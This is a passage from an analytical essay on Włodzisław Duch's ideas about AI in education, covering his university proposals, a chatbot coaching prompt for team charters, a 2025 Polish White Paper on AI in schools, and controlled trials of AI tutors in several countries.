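The cradle raises a different problem, because a baby can't agree to it and someone else decides what counts as good development. Parents might also start watching the cradle's readings instead of the baby. Tools that read mental states can also serve people other than the user. In 2005 Duch's team presented a defence research organisation in Singapore with DISCOVERITY, a proposal for detecting lies from signs such as voice, breathing, pulse and facial expressions.

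Dependence on a machine is easiest to justify in Alter Ego, because dementia destroys memory whether or not the person uses one. But a user who can no longer remember a wedding can't tell whether the machine's description of it is correct, so a relative would have to check.

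## What Duch wants schools and universities to change

When Duch first wrote about education and AI, he focused mainly on the people who build AI systems. His 2018 memo argued that AI still understood real problems far less well than an average person does, that only basic research could change this, and that good education was therefore the key to any AI strategy. He complained that many people building AI systems had never taken a basic AI course or read a good textbook. He wrote that disaster would be certain if an engineer who had learned from the internet built our bridges, and that AI systems are much more complicated than bridges.

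Duch wanted universities to offer a separate computing degree whose students would also take classes in fields such as economics, law or medicine, to see where AI might be useful. He also wanted AI specialisations within other degrees, and international doctoral schools that smaller universities could join. He thought students could get credit for online lectures if somebody recommended a sensible path through them and supervised the projects.

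These plans need teachers, and Duch reported that companies were hiring the best people away from universities. He added that no university could recruit a postdoctoral researcher for less than a German doctoral student's stipend.

The memo also has conflicting aims. Duch promotes his team's work on meta-learning, in which software searches for the model that best fits a set of data, because it lets people build models without deep knowledge of machine learning. This would help a doctor who has data to analyse, but it would also lead to more people building models without ever having taken the basic course.

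By spring 2024, Duch's attention had moved to everyone who uses AI, and he called for education in concentration and critical judgement. On a slide in Gdańsk, he wrote "We need AI in education!" but also noted that most articles on the subject discuss potential benefits and offer few concrete results. The slide cites a 2023 article by Limo and colleagues on ChatGPT as a personal tutor, for the point that pupils remember more when they take an active part in learning. That point supports active lessons whether or not they use a chatbot.

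### A chatbot as team coach

The best example of AI teaching in the Gdańsk slides is a long prompt instructing a chatbot to act as a friendly, wise coach who helps pupils write a team charter. The charter sets out the group's goals, each member's job and how they will work together. Duch doesn't name the prompt's author, so he may have taken it from somebody else.

The chatbot introduces itself and asks the team to describe its project briefly. It must ask one question at a time and wait for each reply. It then asks about the team's goals, who will do what, and rules such as how members will treat each other and who will take notes. Finally, it reminds the team to revisit the charter as the project develops, and fills in a chart with the pupils' answers.

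The coaching chatbot makes the pupils talk to each other before they have a charter, and that conversation provides most of a charter's value. An ordinary chatbot could write one in seconds without the team having agreed to anything. The coach is weaker when the pupils have no ideas, because it is then instructed to help them develop goals, and a tired group can simply accept whatever it suggests. A maths tutor has to hold back much more than this coach, because a maths problem has a correct answer to give away and a team charter doesn't.

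### The case against rote learning and bans

The most detailed statement on schools that Duch has co-written is the White Paper *Sztuczna inteligencja w polskiej szkole* (Brzózka-Złotnicka, Duch and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the Digital Education Section of the Academy's Informatics Committee. The Section speaks only for itself, not for the Academy. The chapters don't name individual authors, so we can't tell which parts Duch wrote.

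The group believes that Polish schools are drifting in a "civilisational crisis". Year after year, pupils memorise the same information, divided into separate subjects, and neither the pandemic nor generative AI has changed this much. The same diagnosis appeared before the White Paper, in almost the same words, in Komitet Informatyki PAN's *Rekomendacje Sekcji Edukacji Cyfrowej Komitetu Informatyki Polskiej Akademii Nauk* (2023). It also fits the article on the humanities that Duch wrote alone, in which he blames school curricula and "incompetent teachers" for deepening the divisions between branches of knowledge, and asks for a shared foundation covering the physical, mental and cultural worlds.

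Brzózka-Złotnicka and colleagues oppose banning AI in schools. They think its spread is inevitable and want school to be the main place where pupils learn to use it responsibly. They write that many head teachers see AI as a cost or a threat and find it easier to forbid than to teach. The spread of AI is a good argument against a general ban, since pupils would keep using it at home without guidance, but a weaker one against keeping it out of particular lessons. A ten-year-old who is learning to write a paragraph may need to do it without AI, and the group also asks teachers to balance AI with traditional methods.

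They also want schools to care about the whole process of learning, and developers to make tools that make their users more intelligent. They argue that most AI products help users finish tasks faster or keep them engaged, often at the expense of skills and knowledge. The skills they list include writing good instructions for AI, programming, judging AI's output and knowing its limits. They want these taught in nearly every subject, including Polish, geography and music, with the technical side left to computing lessons.

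### Hints instead of answers

The group's main teaching rule is that AI should guide pupils towards a solution without giving it to them. Their example is a maths teacher who asks which formula applies, and why, before giving any hint. AI should also prompt pupils to monitor and judge their own thinking (metacognition), for instance by asking what they found difficult. It should also ask critical questions, such as what might be missing from a summary.

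Brzózka-Złotnicka and colleagues base this on research that they say shows chatbots make teaching more efficient but weaken motivation and critical thinking. One work they cite, Gerlich's survey, can't establish cause and effect.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues provided a much better test in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). They assigned whole classes at a Turkish high school, nearly a thousand pupils in all, to one of three groups. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, one group had only their notes and textbook. Another had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. The third had a tutor version of the same model, told to give hints but not the answer. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct solutions and pupils' usual mistakes.

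The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. But in the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only notes and a textbook. Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as the textbook group. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less.

This supports the White Paper's rule as a way to prevent harm. It doesn't show that hints improve learning, because the extra success in practice brought no clear gain in the exam. We also can't say the hints alone prevented the harm, because the tutor was given the correct solutions, while the ordinary chatbot got the answer right only about half the time. Today's models solve school maths far more reliably, so accuracy would matter less in a repeat of the experiment, but a chatbot that is nearly always right is also more tempting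 to copy from.

Newer trials are more encouraging. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with good classroom teaching in a Harvard physics course. Each of 194 students studied one topic with the tutor at home and another in class. The tutor took them through problems one step at a time, using solutions the researchers had written. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and typically spent less time. But the trial covered only two lessons, the tests came straight afterwards, and Harvard students are unusually good at studying alone.

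Google and the education company Eedi tested a tutoring model, LearnLM, with 165 pupils in British secondary schools in 2025. Human tutors checked every message before pupils saw it, and approved about 76% with little or no change. Pupils who worked with LearnLM solved 66.2% of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who worked with human tutors alone. This measure is closer to what schools want, because it shows whether pupils can use what they learned on something new. The trial was small, though, and Google was testing its own product.

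### What happens when the pupil opens another chatbot

In all these trials, researchers chose the tool. At home, a pupil who is tired of hints can open another chatbot and ask for the answer. Michał Kleiber, a member of the Academy, warns more broadly in *AI in education* (2026) that AI may let students skip the activities that develop their knowledge and skills.

Brzózka-Złotnicka and colleagues recognise that pupils may rely on AI too much, but have no technical solution. They argue that traditional exams and coursework no longer test what pupils know. Their best proposal is that teachers should assess how pupils produced their work, through projects, discussions and presentations. A pupil who has copied an answer will probably struggle to defend it in a conversation.

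The argument is convincing for essays written at home, but much less so for exams that pupils sit in a classroom without a phone. Bastani and colleagues discovered the harm from the ordinary chatbot only because they gave such an exam. A school that judged pupils by their practice work would have concluded that the chatbot was a great success. In one place the White Paper objects only to relying on tests alone, which is the more sensible version.

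Assessing the process also takes a lot of time, as Duch's own teaching shows. He gives a ten-hour course for Academia Copernicana, his university's interdisciplinary doctoral school. *Artificial intelligence and the future of scientific thinking* sets out the programme, which covers the history of AI, its similarities to the brain, language models, agents and AI's limits. Each student prepares a two-slide presentation on how AI could help in their own work. This suits people from many fields and makes them think about a real use for AI. But because so many students had enrolled, Duch planned to assess the presentations offline. A chatbot can make two slides, and without a discussion it is hard to tell how much of the thinking the student did.

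### Teachers' time and unequal pupils

The White Paper recommends that teachers act as tutors or companions who support learning, instead of lecturing and then quizzing pupils on facts. Most teachers are far from doing this with AI. *What AI Has Really Changed in Polish Schools* (Skowroński, 2026) cites a survey by the state research institute NASK of nearly a thousand teachers of grades 4 to 8. Three quarters didn't use generative AI at work, and only 6% used it regularly. In another survey, 78% of Polish educators said they saw students using it.

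Teachers also have reason to be tired of reform. In *Szkoła na wirażu*, Kalejta recalls that Poland introduced separate lower secondary schools in 1999 and abolished them in 2017, and that each change brought years of organisational chaos. AI then arrived without regulations or training.

In reply, Brzózka-Złotnicka and colleagues propose long-term training for teachers of every subject, paid for by schools or the ministry. They expect AI to save time by drafting tests, reports and messages to parents. This is plausible, but teachers will save time only after they have learned to use the tools. Schools could also give the AI's hints to the teacher. Rose Wang and colleagues did this in *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), a trial with about 900 human tutors and 1,800 pupils in the United States, where the software suggested what the tutor might say next. Pupils became four percentage points more likely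 to master a topic, and nine points more likely if their tutor had a low rating. This approach also reduces the bypass problem, because a person is talking to the pupil.

Personalised teaching may also widen the gaps between pupils. In a World Bank study in Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) gave secondary pupils six weeks of after-school English lessons with a chatbot and a teacher. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations relative to those of pupils who had no extra lessons, but those who started with better marks gained most. The White Paper's group names inequality as a danger and proposes setting minimum standards for school equipment and buying AI licences centrally. These measures address access, but the Nigerian pupils gained unequally even though they all had access. Differences in how well pupils can use the same tool are harder to fix, and the group's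 plan for a small number of "practice schools", open to exceptionally gifted pupils, could add to them.

Pupils with special needs are the group's strongest example of AI reducing inequality. Software can read text aloud to a pupil with dyslexia, caption a film for one who is hard of hearing, or let one who struggles to write answer by voice. The White Paper also suggests that autistic children could practise conversations with chatbots or avatars. It cites no trials for any of this. Speech tools and captions need little proof because they plainly give pupils access to the lesson, but avatar practice should be tested, since a child might become good at talking to avatars and still find classmates just as difficult.

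Elsewhere, the group is too relaxed about monitoring pupils. It lists automatic analysis of their moods and emotions among AI's benefits for teachers, although it warns about privacy. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer emotions in schools from faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Preparing pupils for work

The chapter on the labour market deals mostly with vocational schools. Brzózka-Złotnicka and colleagues expect graduates of these schools to be the first to bring AI into many workplaces, where they will program robots that work alongside people, run systems that predict faults, and analyse data from sensors. The group wants AI included in vocational curricula, work placements and qualifying exams. It also wants short certificates for skills that pupils learn outside school. In the group's view, most pupils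 need to understand what AI can do in their trade and notice when it is wrong, but not all need to become IT specialists.

The group expects new occupations such as the prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems. The prompt engineer already looks like a poor choice, because newer models understand ordinary requests much better and can write detailed instructions themselves. Knowing how a machine should sound when it works properly will probably stay useful for longer.

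The White Paper wrongly says that 19% of the workforce expects AI to automate more than half of its tasks. The footnote cites a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated that about 19% of American workers had jobs in which language models could affect at least half of the tasks. This was not a prediction by the workers, and an affected task is not always automated.

The chapter also fits poorly with Duch's forecast that AI will first advise people and eventually replace them. If he is right, training people to work alongside AI prepares them for a stage that may not last. That favours teaching general knowledge and judgement over skill with current tools, but it is no reason to skip the training.

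### What the ministry should do, and what it has done

The White Paper asks the education ministry for a national centre to manage AI in schools, with a permanent team of experts and one body clearly in charge. It also wants the ministry to publish national guidelines, fund schools, collect data on what works and keep schools from depending on a single supplier. The group suggests a language model for schools, built on the Polish models Bielik or PLLuM. It complains that public money has gone mainly into equipment. One programme was to buy about 735,000 laptops and tablets for 1.41 billion złoty, without enough technical or teaching support.

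Brzózka-Złotnicka and colleagues are most critical of the ministry's AI training for teachers and want the ministry to stop it urgently. They say it follows one global technology company's idea of AI, is too difficult for most teachers, and focuses on building and configuring tools when teachers need to know how to use them in lessons.

Short courses have continued. In June 2026 the Ośrodek Rozwoju Edukacji, the state centre for teacher development, offered six hours of online workshops on teaching with AI and personalising lessons. The first module begins with the history of AI, then uses generative adversarial networks to explain how AI learns. In these, one network makes images and another is trained to detect the fakes. Chatbots don't learn this way, so the example will do little to help teachers understand why a chatbot invents a quotation. Six hours is also far less than the long-term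 training the White Paper recommends.

The ministry's larger projects look more promising. Skowroński describes an online maths exercise book that the ministry tested with the Warsaw University of Technology. It adjusted the tasks to each student, and more than 50,000 students and 1,000 teachers used it. Students who used it got better results, but Skowroński doesn't say whom they were compared with, and keen students may have used it more. Another programme, ZBADAI, teaches how AI works and what its limits are. It should include 200 schools, 930 teachers and 13,000 students by 2028. That is fewer than five teachers per school, so it is still closer to a pilot than a national system.

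Skowroński also reports on a pilot that Google for Education and the consultancy Dalberg ran in Polish schools. The share of students who described themselves as fully engaged rose from 15% to 37%, but the organisers also warned of cognitive offloading. Engagement is a poor measure of success here because students can enjoy using a chatbot that does their work for them, and the White Paper criticises AI products for pursuing engagement at the expense of skills.

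Some of the ministry's policy resembles what the White Paper recommends, but there is no good evidence that the White Paper influenced it. The ministry's priorities for the 2025/26 school year, announced in May 2025, the same month the White Paper came out, already included sound use of AI by teachers and assessment that gives pupils feedback as they learn. For 2026/27, the education minister's first priority is a wider reform called Kompas Jutra ("Compass of Tomorrow"), which Nowacka (2026) describes as creating schools that are demanding, supportive and good for pupils' development.
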